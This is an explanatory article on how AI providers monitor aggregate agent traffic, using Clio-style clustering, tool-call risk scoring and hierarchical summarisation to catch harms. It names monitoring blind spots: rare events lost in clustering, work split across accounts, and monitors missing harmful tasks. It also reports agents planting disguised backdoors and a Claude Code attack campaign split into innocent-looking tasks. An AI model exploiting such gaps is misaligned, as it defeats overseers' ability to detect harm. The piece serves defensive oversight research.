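# Provider-side aggregate monitoring and rate limiting of deployed AI agents

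## Why some harms from agents show only across many users

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms, sending email, running code or placing phone calls. A chatbot responds when prompted. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* explains that an agent can also work on a schedule, use the logins and card details its user has given it, and build a long-term profile of that user.

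Most safety measures for language models work within a single conversation. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, or filter what the user types. Provider-side aggregate monitoring and rate limiting exist because some harms are not visible in any single conversation. In aggregate monitoring, the company that runs the model analyses the combined activity of many users' agents. Rate limiting, which is usually used alongside it, caps how many actions an account or a group of agents may take in a given period.

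### Who sees what

An agent works in a loop. The user states a task, and the model responds with a tool call, a request to take one action, such as fetching a page or sending a message. Software around the model executes the call and returns the result as text. The model then makes another tool call or finishes. A session is the chain of tool calls one agent makes for one task.

The provider is the company that runs the model and serves it to users and other companies. A deployer is a company, such as the maker of an event-planning app, that builds a product on a provider's model and has its own end users. One company can be both. The destination is the website, inbox, phone line, business or person that an agent's action reaches.

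The user and the model see one conversation, while the deployer sees those of all its own customers. The provider receives every request to its models, because each turn of the loop passes through its servers, but it may not store or examine the text. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly notes that the company running an agent, which the paper calls the "deployer", can see inputs and outputs by default, so it can monitor and log them without new systems. The paper acknowledges that such companies will not account for all agent activity, since some people run models themselves. A provider also cannot see its competitors' traffic.

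*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's data service and slows it down for everyone else. The company running the service can see the queries but cannot identify the account behind them.

### Three polite messages each

Suppose that on one day 200,000 users each ask an agent to find a venue for a party. The agents run similar searches and get similar results, so each one sends polite messages to 3 of the same 400 venues. If the 600,000 messages are spread evenly, each venue receives 1,500, or one every 24 seconds through a ten-hour day. At two minutes per reply, a venue would need 50 hours of staff time to answer them, even though no user's agent sent more than 3 messages.

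Suppose also that the users came through 40 deployers of equal size, all building on one provider's model. The views then look like this:

| Party | What it sees that day |
|---|---|
| One user, and the model in that session | 3 messages |
| One deployer (5,000 users) | 15,000 messages, about 38 to each venue |
| One venue | 1,500 messages from different people, and nothing of the other 399 venues |
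| The provider | 600,000 messages converging on 400 venues |

The venue knows it has a problem but cannot tell whether the cause is one company's agents or more people suddenly wanting parties. It also cannot slow the agents without turning away human customers.

A refusal rule inside the conversation doesn't help here, because its input is the conversation's text, which is the same whether 20 people want a venue that day or 200,000 do. The rule must therefore either allow all 600,000 messages on the busy day or also block the 60 harmless messages on the quiet day. A venue might send an automatic reply saying it is overloaded, which would add some evidence to the conversation, but the messages would already have arrived.

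User feedback fails to reveal these harms because the people giving it are content. Each user asked the agent to send enquiries, and it did. If replies come slowly, the user will probably blame the venue. The venue bears the cost but has no way to rate the agent. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to agents because an agent's order affects vendors, rivals and workers who had no part in authorising it. It adds that agents make the standard remedies harder to apply, because someone must first trace the harm to an actor, and because an agent can repeat an action many times before anyone checks.

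A cap of 50 messages a day per account also fails to prevent the problem. Each user sends only 6% of that allowance, and the cap would permit 10 million messages in all, or 25,000 per venue. Tightening the cap does not help much. Even a limit of one message per account would let 500 messages reach each venue, and it would stop users from comparing three quotes. The harm depends on how many messages each venue receives from all accounts combined, which a provider could cap directly.

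Telling the agents which venues have room would not be enough either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 simulated agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one that could take six jobs a round and one that could take two. When agents running on an OpenAI model could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 went to the larger server. The ten it rejected then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups, and groups that could not see the counts finished sooner.

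Near-identical agents given identical information tend to make the same choice. In a later test, nine agents with unfinished jobs received correct evidence that the larger of two servers had recovered from a failure. In all 24 runs in which agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also had a description of how recovery worked, all nine chose that server. They completed six jobs when eight were possible, and the smaller server went unused. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed if it had chosen the smaller server. Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, spread the requests better in two of the models.

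The venue figures are invented, but a single product could reach that scale. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Roughly a quarter of them used it daily, as Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reported from the same earnings call. The example's 200,000 users would be about 8% of those daily users. Muse can also phone businesses to make reservations for paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026), so a venue that stopped reading its email could still receive requests by phone.

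### Three kinds of aggregate harm

Many messages together harm the venues, though nobody intends harm and no single message deserves a refusal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that many institutions depend on bulk action normally taking time, money or labour, and that AI can reduce these demands enough for actions to overwhelm systems built for human-scale input.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) found broad evidence that agents are flooding government services, but nothing to suggest a severe operational risk to governments. Official responses so far have been small, such as pilots of AI tools, guidance on AI use and narrow restrictions on access. The study predicts that if demand grows, added friction will keep services running but make them worse to use and possibly less fair. Some restaurants in Britain have already added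 friction, with owners increasingly taking bookings by phone to keep agents out, according to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by The Guardian.

Some overloads come from a single source, so detecting them doesn't require aggregate monitoring. Hindustan Times, citing CNN, reported that a New York investor lost access to the booking platform Resy after an agent checked it for tables hundreds of times an hour. An ordinary limit on one account would have caught this activity.

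Coordinated misuse is different because someone intends the combined effect. An operator splits a job across many accounts so that none stands out. A reseller with 500 accounts, each booking two tables under its own name, holds 1,000 tables, yet each account looks like an ordinary diner's. The nearest reported case is again at Resy, where sources told The Insider they had to block many accounts whose bots were booking one popular New York steakhouse. It is unclear from the report whether a few resellers or a great many individual diners were behind those accounts, and the two look much the same to the restaurant. *Who Owns This Agent?* classifies harm from agents by the operator's intent, which is sensible for assigning blame, but a provider can't see intent in the traffic. The provider does have other evidence, such as near-identical instructions from supposedly unrelated accounts.

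The remaining kind of harm comes from one model flaw repeated across many sessions. Suppose the model in the venue example misreads a date written as 7/8 and asks for the wrong day in one of every hundred messages. That produces 6,000 wrong enquiries a day, about 15 per venue, but hardly any user meets more than one, so each looks like a one-off slip. A limit on volume would not catch the flaw, because total traffic is normal and no account behaves suspiciously. To find it, someone has to compare the content or outcomes of many sessions, for example with software that groups similar conversations.

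Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that suggest copies of a model can behave very much alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but can each profit from betrayal, the agents all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety outside the lab, where agents have different histories and come from different companies, but still much less than among people in the same situation.

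The categories overlap in practice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent was doing its own task, but they all adopted the same bad strategy of polling the system 30 times a second to get their jobs in. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

It still helps to know which kind of harm is occurring, because the remedies differ. Closing accounts can stop a tout, but it would punish 200,000 people for asking about a venue. Slowing or spreading out the messages would help the venues, but it would not fix a model that misreads dates, which the provider has to correct.

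### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Nobody can rerun a real day with one agent in place of 200,000 to see how much of the harm came from using separate agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made a similar comparison in simulation. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several users with different goals draw on a resource too small to satisfy them all. They then gave the same requests to each of three arrangements: a coordinator (one agent serving every user), a team (one agent per user, with messaging between agents), and a "silent" team (one agent per user, with no messaging). They tested up to five models in each setting, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement.

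In the first of four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a fix merged into shared software before a release deadline, but the testing machines could not handle every fix in time. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant finding a new slot for a routine one. In the fourth, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people placed a joint food order or made a joint booking, and one person had made an explicit request, such as asking for only a side dish to leave more of the budget for the others.

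The coordinator did better in all four. These are the results Paliskara and colleagues report for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second:

| Setting | Measure | One agent per user, with messaging | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Software release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
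| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 65.3% | 84.3% / 74.2% |
| Group order or booking | Runs that honoured the explicit request | 44% / 37% | 88% / 75% |

The silent team most closely matches the venue example, since agents working for strangers have no channel between them. With the computing budget, it reached 7% and 2% of the best possible value, and in the group orders it rarely honoured the request. But at the clinic, silent teams matched or beat the messaging teams for all but one model. Agents there could read shared patient notes and a shared calendar, which contained much of the information they would otherwise have needed to send in messages.

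Missing information explains only part of the gap. As the computing teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. When the facts arrived piecemeal, some agent held every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the clinic patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book. In at least 94% of completed group-order runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent could see the message at that point in only 47% to 67% of these runs, depending on the model.

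Some of these problems were easy to fix. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team to 95.3%, above its coordinator. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with checkout blocked while messages were unread. The request was then kept in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% when they reran the attempts unchanged. Both fixes require someone with authority over all the agents or the shared platform. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that arrangements that arise on their own may have no such person.

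A simulation like this is good evidence that the arrangement causes the difference in results, because the requests and the models stay the same while the arrangement changes. It cannot show how often such losses occur in the world or how large they are, because the researchers built the scenarios to create scarcity and the teams had at most 52 members. The coordinator is also an imperfect stand-in for a provider, because it reads every request in full and has the users' authority to decide among them. A provider monitoring its traffic has no authority to decide which user gets the venue for a party.

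Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a gathering at which each participant had a personal agent. The agents used up the shared credits and caused trouble for the village as a whole, though each was built around its own user. The organisers had decided against a single central AI, so there was no village with one for comparison.

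## How providers group millions of conversations without reading them

Someone has to compare many sessions to discover that a model misreads dates, as in the venue example. Users send large providers millions of messages a day, more than staff could read, and many are private. Providers therefore have a language model read the conversations. Staff then see only descriptions of what many conversations have in common, with the number of conversations that fit each description.

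Anthropic has described its own system in detail, including the prompts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system under that name, short for "Claude insights and observations". By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed it Anthropic Insights.

### From a transcript to a cluster

Clio starts from a sample of conversations. Analysts can pick conversations at random, which gives each one equal weight. They can instead pick model outputs at random and keep the latest from each conversation, which favours long conversations and so would favour agents that work through many steps. A model can also narrow the sample by answering a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used such a question to select conversations about politics or voting.

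Suppose the sample includes this session. Priya, who lives in Leeds, asks her agent to find a room for her mother Asha's seventieth birthday on 7/8, for 40 people and under £600. The agent runs two searches, opens five web pages and sends enquiries to three venues. In two of the enquiries it asks about 7 August, which is what Priya meant, but in the third it asks about 8 July.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, length or topic. Ordinary code computes simple facets like the number of turns. For the others, a model reads the transcript and answers a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. The prompt's instructions are to use no more than two sentences and to leave out names, locations and other proper nouns. For Priya's session, the model might answer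 "find and contact venues for a family birthday party within a budget".

That summary leaves out Priya and Asha, as the prompt was designed to ensure. It also leaves out the three venues and the wrong date, because the question was about what Priya wanted, not what the agent did. The later stages use only the summary, so they cannot recover any of these details.

Clio then uses a public model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to turn the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers act as the coordinates of a point, and sentences with similar meanings get nearby points. Priya's summary should land close to one about finding a restaurant for a retirement dinner, even though the two share few words, and far from one about repairing a spreadsheet.

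An algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k clusters, where the analyst chooses k. It looks for the grouping that minimises

J = ‖x₁ − m₁‖² + ‖x₂ − m₂‖² + … + ‖xₙ − mₙ‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for summary i, mᵢ is the centre of its cluster (the average of all the cluster's points), and ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖ is the distance between them. The algorithm starts with k guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends partly on the initial guess, so it may not be the best possible grouping.

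For example, three summaries might have the coordinates (1, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 2). In a single cluster, their centre is (2, 2) and J is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. With two clusters, the best grouping puts (1, 1) and (1, 3) together and leaves (4, 2) alone, which reduces J to 2. Adding clusters never raises the lowest possible J, so the formula alone cannot determine how many to use.

Anthropic adjusts k, the number of clusters, to the size of the sample, and k can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the values, because knowing them would help people who run coordinated accounts work out how much activity would escape notice. They also found that conversations form a continuum rather than well-separated groups, but k-means still puts each conversation in exactly one cluster.

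To name a cluster, a larger model reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Priya's cluster might be titled "Find and contact venues for private celebrations".

Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the titles and descriptions, uses k-means to group them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category, and renames the categories to fit what they contain. Clio repeats this until the top level has a manageable number of categories. The target number for each level is the number at the level below multiplied by (top ÷ base)^(1/(L − 1)), where L is the number of levels.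 With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, that factor is one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories. Priya's cluster might go under "Plan social events", and that under "Help with personal and household arrangements".

The analyst can view the clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map. Selecting a cluster shows its description, its breakdown by language or length, and any change over time. The analyst can also colour the map by another facet, for example to see where the model refuses most often. In a run on one million conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest top-level category, with over 10% of the total. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter announcement of the system, lists some smaller clusters, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

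Priya's session would add one to the count of its cluster, and an analyst doing research could not open it.

### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio has four safeguards against showing analysts private information:

1. The prompt for summarising a conversation tells the model to omit private details.
2. Clio drops any cluster below an aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of both accounts and conversations.
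3. The prompt for describing a cluster repeats the instruction to omit private details.
4. A model audits the finished titles and descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster in which it finds private information.

When one safeguard fails, another can still protect people's privacy. Even if the summary of Priya's session named Asha, the cluster's title probably would not, because it has to fit all the other parties too. A threshold also helps when careful wording isn't enough, since a request that only two people in the world would make can identify them without naming anyone.

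Tamkin and colleagues tested these measures on 5,000 conversations. They had a model rate text from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. A score of 2 means the text points to a specific organisation or community, and they counted text scoring 1 or 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

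The model doing the rating is also the auditor that Clio uses as its last safeguard, so both the safeguard and the test would miss a private detail it cannot recognise. To check the auditor, the researchers gave it 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which had invented private details inserted, and it classified 98% correctly. This measured error rate makes a large leak unlikely but does not guarantee against one. Differential privacy can guarantee a mathematical limit on what any one record reveals, but the researchers judged such formal guarantees hard to apply to written descriptions.

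Privacy safeguards also limit what monitoring can detect. Because the summaries omit proper nouns, 200,000 sessions like Priya's would produce a large cluster of venue enquiries, but nothing to show that they all went to the same 400 venues. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the general trade-off and note that the safeguards may hide clusters about particular organisations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company runs a separate version for enforcement, and that authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

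### Accuracy and cost

To measure Clio's accuracy from end to end, the researchers had Claude generate 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts before the researchers gave it the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of them. It placed 94% of the transcripts correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

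Accuracy fell to 84% on a further 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, across 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, both in handling such material and in generating it for the test.

The 94% figure probably overstates Clio's accuracy somewhat. The transcripts came from a model closely related to the one that summarised them, and each started from a single topic, so they were likely tidier than real conversations. Clio was also given the right categories, which made the task easier. When it created its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

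Human reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The main fault in the summaries was that they left out some of the user's requests when a conversation was long and covered several topics. This is a concern for agents because their sessions can be very long.

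Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Of this, $45.00 is for extracting one summary facet, $3.75 for naming the clusters and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and providers charge by the token.

Agent sessions would cost more, because each web page an agent opens adds to the transcript. If the average session ran to 50,000 tokens, the same calculation at 2024 prices would give about $1,274 per 100,000 sessions. That is 26 times as much, but still only about 1.3 cents per session, so price is unlikely to stop a provider from analysing a large sample of agent activity this way. Anthropic has already done so with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a study of about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people.

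### Where clusters mislead

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies through Clio: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions but never saw the conversations, which made mistakes hard to catch.

A poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's staff revise a question many times over several weeks to avoid this. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results needed a privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford results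 because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased.

Anthropic also published its advice to these researchers in the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Much of it concerns questions that force Claude to give an answer even when a conversation is irrelevant. If researchers define a facet as each user's attitude to running, Claude will supply an attitude for every conversation, and might label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations.

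The same thing happens when a facet is about what went wrong. Suppose an analyst asks "What mistake did the agent make?" about 10,000 venue sessions. The answer for Priya's session might be the wrong date, but a session where the agent did everything properly might still get an answer, such as that the agent didn't ask about parking. The clusters would then make it look as if every session had failed. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

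Cluster descriptions also tend to overstate harm. Clio's prompts include the instruction that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which helps safety staff find problems but exaggerates those problems for other readers. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being described as "uncredentialed legal advice". A cluster's title may also reflect its most worrying conversations more than its typical ones.

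Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Small differences in how Claude phrases its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, yet each counts towards only one cluster. Anthropic advises using fixed categories to measure how common something is, then clusters to see what each category contains.

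Clio can also miss rare events because they involve too few sessions. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in 5 of 100,000 sessions. Those five points contribute very little to the k-means objective J, so k-means will usually leave them at the edge of a larger cluster whose title describes something else. If they did form their own cluster, it would fall below the aggregation threshold, and Clio would drop it or merge it with others. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

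The date flaw from the venue example affects about 3% of the 200,000 sessions, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 300 cases, but clustering by request would group them with the correct enquiries. A multiple-choice facet for whether any message contradicted the user's instructions could reveal them, but someone would have to think to include it. The model reading the transcripts would also have to interpret the date 7/8 correctly, and if it shared the agent's flaw, it would miss the error.

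Clio's published accuracy figures come from facets about the topic of a conversation, and Anthropic warns against citing them for facets that judge how a model behaved. Those judgements need their own checks. METR, for example, had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would take without AI, compared the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated.

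### How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft analyse usage

The main alternative to clustering is to choose the categories in advance. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. A tool removed personal details, and then a model assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher saw the text. Fixed categories let researchers compare one month with another, but a new kind of use is put into "other" or the closest existing category.

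The researchers checked the model's labels against human labels on 149 WildChat messages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model scored 0.83 on whether a message was related to work and 0.56 on its topic. In both cases it agreed with the majority human label more closely than people agreed with one another. It scored only 0.14 on whether the user seemed satisfied, but agreement between people was also low, at 0.20. This supports Anthropic's caution about judgement facets and suggests that better models alone won't make them reliable, because people reading the same messages often disagree too.

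*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It used about 15 million interactions, which automated systems matched to 4,000 work tasks. The interactions came from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the Gemini API, which deployers' software uses to reach the model. The study excludes Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace because Google keeps no logs for them, according to Axios' *Google* (2026).

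For *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues classified a sample of about 5.5 million sessions of M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant. They worked in what they call an "eyes-off" environment, which prevents anyone from viewing the raw data, and reported a figure only if it drew on at least five users from five customers. Other studies set higher thresholds. Chatterji and colleagues reported no group smaller than 100 users, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's consumer chatbot Bing Copilot, used aggregates of more than 200. Counts and colleagues also ignored any work activity that made up less than 0.05% of the total, to avoid counting classification errors, so fixed categories can lose rare events too.

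OpenAI now publishes regular updates in two parts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers personal accounts, and OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* covers organisations. Each provider leaves out a different part of its traffic:

| Study | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues (Anthropic) | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Business customers, including everyone using the API |
| Chatterji and colleagues (OpenAI) | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business, enterprise and education plans; users who opted out of model training; under-18s; logged-out users; deleted chats; banned accounts |
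| OpenAI, individual data | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise use and the coding agent Codex |
| Iscenko and colleagues (Google) | Gemini app, AI Mode and Gemini API | Gemini Enterprise and Google Workspace |
| Counts and colleagues (Microsoft) | M365 Copilot Chat | Educational institutions, data under EU storage rules, and actions inside applications, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook |

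Most of these exclusions protect customers or respect their contracts, but they also remove much of what agents do. In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT. OpenAI's figures for individuals leave out Codex entirely. Excluding banned accounts also removes many of the people most likely to have misused the system.

If a deployer built Priya's agent on a provider's API, her session could appear in Google's study but not in the studies of Claude.ai or ChatGPT. The OpenAI and Microsoft studies also classify what the user was trying to do, so they would count her three enquiries as a kind of communication or planning, regardless of which venues received them.

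## Finding patterns in agent actions and deciding when to intervene

Studies of what users ask for leave out what their agents did in response, much of which can be seen in the agents' tool calls. Priya's agent made ten: two searches, five page visits and three enquiries to venues. The model writes each enquiry as a structured request with the name of a tool, the recipient's address and the text to send. A provider that keeps these requests can count them by type or by recipient. It can also assess how much damage each one could do and whether anyone could undo it.

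### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, picked at random from the company's public API. For each call, Claude read the surrounding context, such as the deployer's instructions and the conversation so far, and gave two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one that it is working independently. Anthropic then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster. These are some of the clusters with high scores on one measure or both:

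| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls carried little risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

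All of these figures are a model's estimates. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a deployer's staff may review an agent's work later, where the provider can't see it. The risk and autonomy scores have no fixed definition for each level, so they are better for comparing two clusters than for judging one.

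Claude also could not tell real actions from tests. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. It cannot know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, because the provider sees the model's request to act, but the deployer's software decides whether to carry it out.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, which makes irreversible steps look rarer than they would in a count of tasks. An agent that edits a file 500 times adds 500 times as many calls to the total as one that makes a single payment. If sessions averaged 50 calls and none had more than one irreversible call, 40% of sessions would include one.

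Like a refusal rule, a score for each action can miss harm that arises only from many actions together. Each of the 600,000 enquiries in the venue example would get a low risk score, close to 1, and so would their average. To detect the overload, the provider would have to count the enquiries sent to each recipient, which the study did not set out to do.

### Joining requests into sessions

Anthropic analysed single calls because it could not reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same session. Each turn of an agent's loop reaches the provider as a separate request, and the deployer's software keeps track of how the requests are connected. That software often sends the earlier conversation with each request, which is how Claude could read the context of a call. But a deployer can shorten the history, or divide a task among several agents, each with its own history.

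Suppose Priya's deployer hands each of the three enquiries to a separate agent. The provider then receives a request to ask one venue about 8 July, but the request does not show that Priya meant 7 August. The provider also cannot tell whether the three enquiries came from one customer comparing prices or from three customers. Without sessions, it cannot determine how many steps a task took, whether an agent later corrected its own mistake, or which harmless-looking steps tend to come before a harmful one.

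Anthropic can link requests from Claude Code because it makes the product, so it could measure how long the agent worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. API traffic covers thousands of customers' products, including agents that book venues, and there the provider sees only separate calls. Anthropic has called for shared research on linking requests in ways that protect privacy.

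A provider that linked requests into sessions would still have to link related sessions to each other. In 2025 attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with outside software splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

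### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A single click on a website button looks the same whether it is part of testing the site or part of a click farm, an operation that produces fake clicks on adverts to collect money from advertisers. A model can look for patterns across many interactions only if it can read them together, and agent transcripts are usually too long for that.

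*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's method. A model first summarises each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the world as a result, and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. At 300 tokens each, 400 summaries would total 120,000 tokens, fewer than a single long interaction may contain.

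The report breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites interactions that illustrate them. It also assigns the activity a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews it. For a click farm, 400 summaries might each describe opening a page and clicking an advert, while the second summary could show that the user does nothing else.

The prompt contains a list of known harms and an instruction to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. This instruction let the model flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. The most harmful behaviour Anthropic had found by then among users other than known testers was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

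Anthropic's safety staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. The second-stage reports are harder to check because they draw broader conclusions. A reviewer who agreed that a report suggested a violation would read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions, because a model that had misjudged a user might cite only the interactions that supported its mistake. Sumers and colleagues say that the reports were highly reliable but give no error rate.

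Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results from an outside test in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave agents harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, in an isolated environment and had other models monitor them. The monitors recognised 77% of the harmful tasks on average. They did better when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its commands, since a command to copy photographs could be part of a backup or a theft. Hierarchical summarisation improved the results by up to 13% and helped more when the monitor was the newer of two Claude models. Tian and colleagues still considered monitoring too unreliable to use alone.

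Today's models would probably do better than the 2025 models in that test. The test was also narrower than Anthropic's use of the method, because each case was one short task (at most 15 steps by default) rather than hundreds of interactions by one user. The score counted only the harmful tasks that a monitor caught, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Summarising by user can miss an operation spread across many accounts. A click farm run from one account would fill that account's report, but if the operator split the work among 500 accounts, each report might describe a few minutes of ordinary browsing. To find such an operation, a provider has to group activity across accounts before summarising it.

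### How Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement

Anthropic uses the enforcement version of Clio to find patterns in agent actions and decide when to intervene. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs have no aggregation thresholds and skip the final privacy audit. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results, which they can link to individual accounts.

These changes give up much of the privacy protection, but enforcement would hardly work without them, because a threshold would hide a small ring of accounts and staff cannot ban an account they cannot identify. The runs cover Claude.ai and part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API. They exclude some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after serving them.

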